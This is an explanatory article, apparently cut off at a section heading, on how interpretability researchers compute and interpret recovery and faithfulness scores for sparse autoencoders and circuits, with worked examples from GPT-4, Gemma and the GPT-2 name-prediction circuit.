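# What the fraction of performance recovered says about how complete an explanation of a neural network is

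## How a recovery score is computed

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. They often test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part with a simpler stand-in, running the model, and measuring how much of its performance remains. The result is a percentage called the recovery score. A score of 100 per cent means the model does as well with the stand-in as it did intact, and 0 per cent means it does no better than the baseline, a deliberately damaged version of the same model. Researchers usually report the score as "loss recovered" or "faithfulness", depending on what the stand-in is.

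### What researchers replace, and with what

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Heads, MLPs and the single neurons inside an MLP are all components of the model. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Later components take these numbers as input.

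The usual measure of the whole model's performance is its next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. A lower loss means better performance.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active features in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. To score an autoencoder, they replace the original activation with the rebuilt one and run the rest of the model.

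A transcoder is also sparse, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compares an autoencoder and a transcoder on the same MLP. The autoencoder reconstructed the MLP's output from that output itself, while the transcoder used only the MLP's input. A transcoder therefore replaces a computation, while an autoencoder replaces only a representation.

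A circuit is a subset of the model's own components and connections that researchers propose carries out some behaviour. The stand-in is the model with everything outside the circuit (the complement) switched off, so researchers don't train a new network.

Switching off takes some care, because later components will read whatever number sits in the vacant place. Ablation means overwriting an activation so that the information it carried is gone, and there are several ways to do it:

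- Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros.
- Mean ablation overwrites it with its average over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation overwrites it with the value it takes on another input.

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, which replaces all or part of an activation with a value from another run of the model.

### The formula

Scoring a stand-in takes three runs over the same text: one with the model intact, one with the stand-in, and one with the baseline. Then

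recovery score = (baseline loss − loss with the stand-in) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the model with the stand-in has a loss of 3.2, and the model with the part zeroed has a loss of 13.0. Zeroing the part raises the loss by 10.0. Using the stand-in instead avoids 9.8 of that increase, so the score is 98 per cent. At these losses, the intact model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 5 per cent, the model with the stand-in about 4 per cent, and the model with the part zeroed about two in a million.

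*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) writes the same quantity as one minus the unrecovered share of the gap, which here is 1 − 0.2/10.0. It uses zero ablation as the baseline, so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0 per cent and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 100 per cent.

The invented figures are close to real ones. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* is the online record of a sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. It lists a loss of 2.94 for the intact model, 3.05 with the autoencoder and 12.44 with the activation ablated, which gives a score of 0.99. It also lists an explained variance of 0.75, so the rebuilt activation is missing about a quarter of the original's variation, yet using it raises the loss by only 0.11.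 The score measures only the effect on average loss, so it can't be used to determine whether the missing quarter matters for anything else.

For circuits, researchers mostly swap the loss for a measure tied to one behaviour. The usual choice is the logit difference: the model's raw score (its "logit") for the right answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong answer. Call the measure m. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compute

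faithfulness score = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(model) − m(everything ablated))

This is the earlier formula with the signs reversed, because a high logit difference is good and a high loss is bad. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation and interpret the baseline as the model's "prior" performance, meaning its performance with information about the task in general but none about the particular sentence. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the ratio because both ends of its scale have a meaning. The ratio is still widely used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that scored entries with measures derived from it, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) follows the measures of Marks and colleagues as the standard protocol.

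Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known figure of this kind. It studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts "Mary" after an opening like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The full model's logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56. A circuit of 26 attention heads fell short by 0.46, or 13 per cent, so it recovered 87 per cent.

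The two versions give the same score when the fully ablated model gives both answers the same logit. Otherwise they can differ widely. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 2 for the fully ablated model, plain division gives 75 per cent and the version with a baseline gives 50 per cent.

### Scores above 100 per cent and below zero

Both formulas can give scores below 0 or above 100 per cent. In the worked example, a stand-in with a loss of 14.0 would do more harm than zeroing the part, and would score −10 per cent. Under plain division, a negative score instead means that the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

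Scores above 100 per cent are common with circuits, because a circuit can leave out components that reduce the model's performance. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. If helpful components add 6 to a logit difference and unhelpful ones subtract 2, the full model has a logit difference of 4. With a baseline of zero, a circuit containing only the helpful components scores 150 per cent.

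*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case. It studies "garden-path" sentences, whose opening words invite a reading that later turns out wrong. In Pythia-70m, another small language model, the circuit for one sentence type scored 0.20 and the circuit for a second type scored 3.48, or 348 per cent. According to the paper, the second circuit had probably missed many of the features that favour the garden-path reading. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved unsteadily towards 1, and getting close took many hundreds of features. The circuit that scored 348 per cent therefore matched the model much less closely than one scoring, say, 90 per cent would have.

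How much an overshoot matters depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that "faithfulness" has covered two aims: finding the components that help with a task, and finding every component that strongly affects performance, whether it helps or hurts. They therefore use a separate measure for each. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which an overshoot raises. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which treats both overshoots and shortfalls as error.

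The ratio can also become a very large positive or negative number when the denominator is small, which happens when the intact model barely beats the baseline on a sentence. It therefore matters whether researchers average before dividing, as Marks and colleagues do, or compute a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios, as in the garden-path study.

### Four choices behind the number

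The recovery score depends on the explanation being tested and on the researcher's choice of baseline, replacement value, metric and set of inputs.

The score depends on the baseline, which determines the size of the loss gap to be recovered. If the baseline loss were 5.0 instead of 13.0, the stand-in from the worked example would score 90 per cent, even with its own loss unchanged.

The replacement value determines what the ablated components still contribute. For an autoencoder, it affects the score only through the baseline. For a circuit, it affects the score twice, because the same kind of value replaces the components outside the circuit when the circuit runs and every component when the baseline runs. Zeros remove everything a component carried, while averages and resampled values preserve whatever is constant across the inputs, which leaves the circuit less to compute. With resampling,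 the choice of the other input also matters. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an IOI sentence in which a random name replaces one of the original names. The task is then to choose the right name over a random one, which is not the same as producing the right name.

A logit difference compares only two answers, so a circuit could match the model's margin between "Mary" and "John" exactly while giving most of the probability to some third word. Probabilities have a different weakness, which is that when a model is nearly certain, large changes inside it make only small changes in probability. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and looked for the neurons that make it continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". The full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When 11 neurons are kept and the others are zeroed,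 the probability is 95 per cent of that, or about 0.93. Scored by the logarithm of the odds for "eat" against everything else, the same circuit reaches only about 67 per cent of the full model's value.

On other metrics, a lower number is better. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness by the distance between the circuit's result and the model's. This distance can be the absolute difference in task score or the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

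The set of inputs is the easiest of the four to overlook. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and their score of 87 per cent applies only to sentences from those templates. When they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, the full GPT-2 small model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23 per cent of the time. They had not worked out the mechanism on such sentences, which the original score does not cover.

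| Work | Stand-in | Baseline (0 per cent) | Replacement value | Metric | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Sparse autoencoder, layer 12 | Activation zeroed | Zeros, in the baseline only | Next-token loss | 409,600 tokens of general text |
| Marks and colleagues | Circuit of autoencoder features | Everything mean-ablated | Means over the task's data | Log-probability difference between two verb forms | Four patterns of subject–verb agreement |
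| Wang and colleagues | Circuit of 26 attention heads | None subtracted | Means over sentences with three unrelated names | Logit difference between two names | 15 sentence templates |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Circuit of 11 neurons | None subtracted | Zeros | Probability of "eat" | One prompt |

Each of these choices involves further choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) break ablation alone into six decisions, such as whether to overwrite a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six decisions the same way. Marks and colleagues leave the model's first layers intact when they score a circuit, because those layers mostly recognise particular words, and the test sentences may not contain the same words as the sentences used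 to find the circuit. That is a sensible reason, but it means the score covers only part of the model.

The circuit's size should also be reported with the score, since a circuit containing the whole model always gets 100 per cent. Marks and colleagues recovered most of the performance on their task with fewer than 100 features. The circuit they then labelled by hand and described as an algorithm had 86 features and error terms and scored 0.21.

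### Three claims a high score might support

A reader who sees "98 per cent" could take it as evidence for any of the following:

- The stand-in reproduces the model's behaviour on these inputs.
- Nothing else in the model matters for that behaviour.
- The stand-in works by the same steps as the model.

The score directly tests the claim about behaviour, within the limits of the metric and the averaging. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a circuit faithful if every connection outside it can be ablated without changing the model's behaviour on the task. They argue that this property justifies studying the circuit in place of the full model.

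The claim that nothing else matters needs another test, and Wang and colleagues explain why with a toy case. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run side by side, and the model gives the right answer if either one does. Either circuit alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, yet an account that mentions only one has left out half of what the model uses. The remedy is a completeness test, in which the researcher ablates the circuit, or parts of it, and looks at what the model can still do. ("Complete" is a technical term in this setting, and a circuit may pass the test without being a full explanation in the everyday sense.)

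The test has more than one version. Wang and colleagues remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and check that the two still perform alike. Marks and colleagues compute the recovery score of the complement, which is what remains of the model without the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the complement, and gives the ideal scores as 1 for the circuit and 0 for the complement. The 11-neuron circuit for "eat" does not meet this ideal. After Korznikov and colleagues zeroed those 11 neurons, the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so something outside the circuit can also produce the word.

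Researchers also test whether every component in the circuit is necessary. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists this as a separate criterion, called minimality.

The claim about steps is the hardest to check, because every quantity in the formula measures output. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per input could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly. Its loss-recovered score would be 100 per cent, but it would in effect be a lookup table and give no insight into how the model represents anything. They regard good reconstruction from few features as necessary but not sufficient.

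In ordinary models the true steps of the computation aren't known, so an explanation can't be checked against them directly. This is why Korznikov and colleagues call faithfulness metrics proxies. Their small story model allows a partial check. Only eight neurons per MLP can be active at a time, so the vectors that add up to the MLP's output are known exactly. The researchers trained a transcoder on one such MLP, with the right dictionary size and number of active features, and it predicted the MLP's output with a normalised error of only 0.01. They then matched each true output vector to the closest one the transcoder had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder did better on both measures, but although it reproduced the output almost perfectly, the vectors it learned still differed from the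 ones the model adds together.

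## A sparse autoencoder in GPT-4: what 98 per cent is measured against

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. The autoencoder has 16 million features and learned from the activations of 40 billion tokens. These activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads and adds its output to, so later layers receive all their information about the text through it.

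When they put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4, the model recovered 98.2 per cent of its loss, with zero ablation as the baseline. They give this number only in a footnote. In the main text, they instead report how much pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's main training run) an ordinary language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place. It would need 10 per cent of the pretraining compute that GPT-4 needed.

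Both figures describe the same rise in loss. The autoencoder removes less than 2 per cent of GPT-4's performance on one scale, and on the other it reduces GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### From a loss to an amount of compute

The compute figure relies on a regularity called a scaling law. When a laboratory trains models of the same design with more and more compute, their loss falls along a smooth curve. The calculation then has three steps:

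1. Run the model with the stand-in and measure its loss.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches that loss.
3. Divide this by the compute that the full model used.

In the previous section's worked example, the loss was 3.0 with the model intact, 3.2 with the stand-in and 13.0 with the part zeroed. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The table adds a lower baseline loss of 5.0, which mean ablation might give.

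| Loss with the stand-in | Score, baseline 13.0 | Score, baseline 5.0 | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 98% | 90% | 10% |
| 3.4 | 96% | 80% | 1% |
| 3.6 | 94% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 4.0 | 90% | 50% | 0.001% |

As before, changing the baseline lowers the score of the stand-in with a loss of 3.2 from 98 to 90 per cent. Lower in the table, the gap between the two scores widens, and the compute figure falls much faster than either. Real scaling curves are steeper at low compute, so the last rows exaggerate the drop, but the general pattern holds. Large reductions in loss come early in training and at small scale. A very good model's loss is only slightly lower than a mediocre one's, so the difference between them takes up only the last few percentage points of a zero-ablation score.

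Neither the 10 per cent nor the 98.2 per cent measures how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder explains. Both are calculated from the same average loss, at one layer, and two models with equal losses can make different mistakes. But the 10 per cent gives the reader some idea of what a shortfall means, because it is based on a comparison with a working language model.

### Why zeroing makes a high score easy

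Gao and colleagues object to the zero-ablation score because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well. An autoencoder can make the model perform much worse and still get a high score.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' measurements of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, show how bad the baseline can be. The intact model had a loss of 2.54, and zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raised it to 30.36. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model with no information, which gave every token the same probability, would have a loss of about 12.5. The zeroed model does far worse than that because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. Its later layers never received a vector of zeros in training, so training did not shape how they respond to one.

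An autoencoder at that layer gave a loss of 3.44 and scored 96.8 per cent. If the baseline were the uniform guess, it would score about 91 per cent.

The effect of zeroing also varies a great deal from one part of the model to another. These four rows all come from Gemma-7B and from autoencoders of the same standard design:

| Where the autoencoder sits | Loss with the part zeroed | Loss with the autoencoder | Rise over the intact model | Score |
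|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 16.15 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 95.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 97.7% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 3.44 | 0.90 | 96.8% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 0.03 | 32.8% |

The first two autoencoders increase the loss by the same amount but get different scores. The MLP autoencoder increases the loss by about a thirtieth as much as the one above it, yet gets about a third of the score. Zeroing a single MLP barely raises Gemma's loss, because the residual stream carries the rest of the information past it, so there is little loss to recover. Comparing percentages across sites would therefore make the MLP autoencoder look by far the worst of the four.

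### What mean ablation fixes

Zero ablation is also a weak baseline because an autoencoder gets credit for merely reproducing the average activation. Most activations vary around a nonzero value. An autoencoder with no active features outputs only its bias, which is a fixed vector. If the bias is close to that value, the model performs much better than it would with zeros.

One of the Gemma autoencoders, for the MLP at layer 6, averaged 0.2 active features per token, so on at least four tokens in five it used none and output the same vector. It scored 42 per cent. Another, for attention at layer 27, averaged 0.0 active features after rounding and scored 121 per cent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked into this and found that their text differed from Gemma's training data, and that replacing the activation with its mean improved the model on this text.

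With mean ablation as the baseline, a constant output at the mean scores 0 per cent, which is appropriate because a constant explains none of the variation in the activation. But the attention example shows that this baseline can fail too. If the mean-ablated model does better than the intact one, the denominator becomes negative and the score becomes meaningless.

Mean ablation doesn't turn a residual-stream score into an absolute measure either. If the researcher overwrites the whole stream with one average vector at every position, no information about the text reaches the later layers, so the model can do no better than predict common tokens everywhere. This is a more sensible baseline than a loss of 30, but any working language model still performs far better, and so does one whose stream is replaced with the output of any halfway decent autoencoder. The baseline of 5.0 in the worked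 example is probably generous for this site.

### Would GPT-2 "recover" 90 per cent of GPT-4?

Researchers had argued about this before the GPT-4 result appeared. In April 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their gated autoencoder on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. A gated autoencoder computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. The paper compared this design with the standard one using loss recovered, measured from zero ablation.

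Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the GPT-4 study, asked in a post under the name "leogao" why zero ablation should be the relevant baseline. Gao wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 per cent of GPT-4's loss on this metric, although GPT-2 obviously explains only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Gao suggested compute as a more natural unit.

The GPT-2 figure was a guess, and Gao offered no measurement for it. The table above shows why it is plausible. With an intact loss of 3.0 and a baseline of 13.0, any model with a loss of 4.0 scores 90 per cent. A model with that loss typically gives the right next token a probability of about 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the intact model. The formula doesn't require the stand-in to have any connection to the model's internals, so a separate, weaker language model can get the same score as an autoencoder.

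Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the gated-autoencoder paper, both replied, and neither defended zero ablation as a good absolute measure. Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. He said the choice made no difference to the paper, which only compared two kinds of autoencoder. Conmy explained that the team had mostly used zero ablation for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. It was also a little easier to explain, because mean ablation requires specifying which inputs the mean comes from.

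Nanda is right about comparisons. For autoencoders at the same site in the same model, on the same text, the intact loss and the baseline loss are constants. The score is then a linear function of the loss with the autoencoder inserted, so changing the baseline can't change the ranking.

The fraction of performance recovered can still make a large improvement look small. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, a standard autoencoder with about 14 active features scored 96.8 per cent, and a gated one with about 13 scored 99.3 per cent, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. But the standard autoencoder raised the model's loss by 0.90 and the gated one raised it by 0.21, an increase more than three-quarters smaller.

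Conmy objected to compute as a unit because the calculation is resource-intensive and needs information about smaller language models that the autoencoder alone can't provide. Nanda also thought it would be hard to fit the scaling laws precisely enough. Conmy first argued that compute figures would not transfer between sites either, since an autoencoder degrades the model little in an attention layer but a lot in the residual stream. Gao answered that small models need few resources compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Gao added that different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information, which is a problem for every measure based on reconstruction. Conmy then withdrew the point about transfer, because one can rescale a compute figure against a baseline just as one rescales a loss.

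In practice they agreed on a simpler solution, and Conmy said the revised paper would list the raw losses so that readers could scale them as they wished. The comparisons in the Gemma table above are possible only because the team did this.

### Explained variance is a different measure

A better baseline makes the loss easier to interpret, but it doesn't test whether the autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses. Researchers who have tested this mostly worked with another percentage, explained variance:

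explained variance = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to mean activation)

Explained variance has the same form as a recovery score, in that always outputting the mean activation gives 0 and a perfect copy gives 1. But it is calculated by comparing the activation's values with those of the copy, without running the rest of the model, while loss recovered depends only on what the rest of the model does with the copy.

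Explained variance and the fraction of loss recovered can therefore differ widely. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but later layers use only the second, which accounts for the other 10 per cent. An autoencoder that rebuilds only the first number has an explained variance of 0.9 but, measured against mean ablation, recovers none of the loss. One that rebuilds only the second has an explained variance of 0.1 and recovers all of it.

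Squared error and loss can also diverge in real autoencoders, though less extremely. Gao and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 small, including TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. At the same squared error, TopK autoencoders gave a lower loss than the other designs. Squared error and loss followed a regular curve when the team varied only the size of the dictionary, but that relation did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training.

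An autoencoder's errors also affect the model's performance. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They split each error into a part that a linear function of the original activation could predict and a part that it could not. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, increasing the dictionary size left the unpredictable part about the same size. The tokens that larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders did. Loss or variance averaged over all tokens does not show this.

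Studies disagree about how damaging these errors are for their size. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that autoencoder errors raise the loss more than random changes of equal length do. Two later studies found that this gap disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. The choice of comparison matters here too, because a model may be robust to changes in directions that its activations rarely take.

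### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether high explained variance means that an autoencoder has found the right features. (Three of them also wrote *Sparse Transformer*, the study of a small story model described in the previous section.) Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they began with artificial activations.

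They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these features on average. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. This is easier than working with a real model, where the researcher has to guess both numbers.

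In one version of the test, all the true features were equally common. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained around 0.67 of the variance but found almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. TopK found 99.9 per cent of the true features. The researchers attribute this to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which allows fewer other ways of rebuilding the activation.

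The other version was more realistic, with a few very common features and many rare ones. Here all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. The share of true features recovered, which explained variance is supposed to indicate, therefore differed by a factor of about five between autoencoders with the same score.

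Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, partly because of how frequencies were spread in this test. The most common 8 per cent of features produce a little over half of all feature activations, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance with those alone. But uneven frequencies don't fully explain how reconstruction can be good when few features are recovered. In the test with equally common features, three designs still rebuilt most of the variance from vectors that matched almost none of the features. With thousands of vectors to choose from in 100 dimensions, many different combinations of 20 come reasonably close to a given activation. Mathematicians who study sparse dictionaries already knew that, without strong conditions, good reconstruction doesn't identify a unique dictionary.

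The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike features in language, where "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features. It measures recovery by the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned match. With 100 active features, BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.89 but a similarity of only 0.49, while TopK had an explained variance of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.83.

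These results support explained variance more than the researchers' summary suggests. Ranking the eight autoencoders they tested by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with one neighbouring pair swapped. On this benchmark, explained variance was a good guide to which autoencoders had found more features, though a poor one to how many each had found.

### Autoencoders with random parts

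For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of control. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder reads an activation and computes which features are active and how strongly. The decoder holds one vector for each feature and adds up the vectors of the active ones. If training finds meaningful features, an autoencoder that cannot learn one of these halves should do much worse. They built three such controls:

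- **Frozen decoder.** Every feature's vector keeps its random starting value, and training changes only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, and training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each feature's vector may move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

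They trained all of these, and ordinary autoencoders, on 500 million tokens of web text, using the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance, they measured how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment (probing, where guessing scores 0.5). They also measured whether swapping feature values can change one fact without changing others (editing), for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

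| Autoencoder | Explained variance, Gemma / Llama | Probing, Gemma / Llama | Editing, Gemma / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.49 |

The controls often come close to the trained autoencoder on probing, editing and automatic interpretability scores. To produce the interpretability scores, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. For features in Gemma, the predictions were right 90 per cent of the time with the trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 88 per cent with the soft-frozen one.

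Only the soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained autoencoders on explained variance. The two controls with a fully random encoder or decoder score between a third and a half lower. Across both models and several designs, the trained autoencoders beat the controls by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Explained variance was therefore the most reliable of the three measures for separating learned features from random ones.

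The study also put the rebuilt activations back into the models and measured the loss and the KL divergence from the original predictions, with results in an appendix. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder did modestly worse than trained autoencoders, while the soft-frozen decoder closely matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained ReLU autoencoders. ReLU is the oldest of the designs, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it had the worst loss recovered of the seven in SAEBench. Matching it is therefore a weaker result than matching the same design without the constraint. Still, the result shows that an autoencoder can reach a respectable loss with feature vectors that have stayed fairly close to random.

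How much this limits the vectors is a matter of interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted movement as very limited, and calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature falling within reach of any of the 73,728 starting vectors in Gemma is below one in 10^315. But a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a true feature and turns that far towards it, its cosine similarity to the feature rises to 0.6. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about a true feature even though it can't point straight at it.

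The researchers also tried tighter limits. With a limit of 0.95, explained variance in Gemma fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This result supports their complaint about the editing measure more than a complaint about reconstruction.

The fully frozen decoder in the table drew its vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tended to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance in Gemma was 0.43 instead of 0.57. A control can therefore gain a fair amount of explained variance from matching the overall shape of the data, without any individual feature being right.

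Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that their results are a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three controls beside it, on the same data and preferably with several random seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. Readers could then compare an explained variance of 0.85 with, for example, the 0.57 reached with random vectors, and see how much of it required no learned features. They did not run these controls on transcoders.

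### How researchers report the score now

Researchers now defend loss recovered for narrower uses, and few still defend it as a measure of how much of a model they have explained. It can rank autoencoders at the same site in a model, as Nanda argued. It can also show when an autoencoder rebuilds most of an activation but drops the part that affects behaviour, a failure that squared error misses. Gao and colleagues kept loss among their measures for this reason, alongside tests of whether the features match known concepts, whether they have simple explanations, and whether removing one affects only a few of the model's predictions.

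SAEBench takes a similar approach. Karvonen and colleagues still define loss recovered against zero ablation, but it is one of eight measures, which they decline to combine into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary. Their results show that reconstruction alone can miss an autoencoder's strengths. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together in a nested dictionary, were only middling on loss recovered, but at the usual numbers of active features they did best on five of the eight measures.

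Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 features to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered for every design. It also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Absorption is a fault in which a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature has taken over. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. For most designs, a researcher who chose the largest dictionary because it had the best score would also have chosen the one with the least dependable features.

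Papers from 2026 differ in which measure they emphasise. The sanity-check study uses explained variance as its main measure of reconstruction and reports loss in an appendix. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still reports loss recovered from zero ablation, along with the relative size of the reconstruction error and the share of features that never activate. It proposes a decoder that saves storage by giving each feature's vector only a few non-zero entries. Its main result for Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, is that this design keeps 84 per cent of the loss recovered by an ordinary autoencoder while using 293 times fewer learned decoder values.

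That 84 per cent is a share of the ordinary autoencoder's score, which is itself a percentage. Even if the ordinary autoencoder had been perfect, a score of 84 per cent in the worked example would mean a loss of 4.6 instead of 3.0, and a typical probability for the right token of about 1 per cent instead of 5. Mendoza-Smith uses the figure to compare designs at the same site, where the zero baseline does not affect the ranking. Judging how well Qwen still works with the smaller autoencoder in place requires the raw losses.

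## The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2: zero, mean and resampled values

The replacement value matters most for circuits, because every component outside the circuit outputs it while the circuit runs. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, had a score of 87 per cent when Wang and colleagues published it in 2022. Other researchers have since scored the same circuit with different replacement values and settings, and got some scores that were much lower and others well above 100 per cent.

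### How the circuit finds the name

In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and appears twice. Mary is the indirect object and appears once. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. Different attention heads carry out these steps:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Four induction heads produce the same signal by another route, using the output of two previous-token heads.
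2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and reduce the next group's attention to "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The other ten heads in the circuit are two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which contribute little unless a researcher ablates the main ones.

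Wang and colleagues checked individual steps as well as the circuit's overall performance. For instance, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is direct evidence about the mechanism that the score of 87 per cent does not include.

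The score also doesn't measure how much the MLPs, a large part of the model, contribute, because the researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

### The completeness and minimality tests

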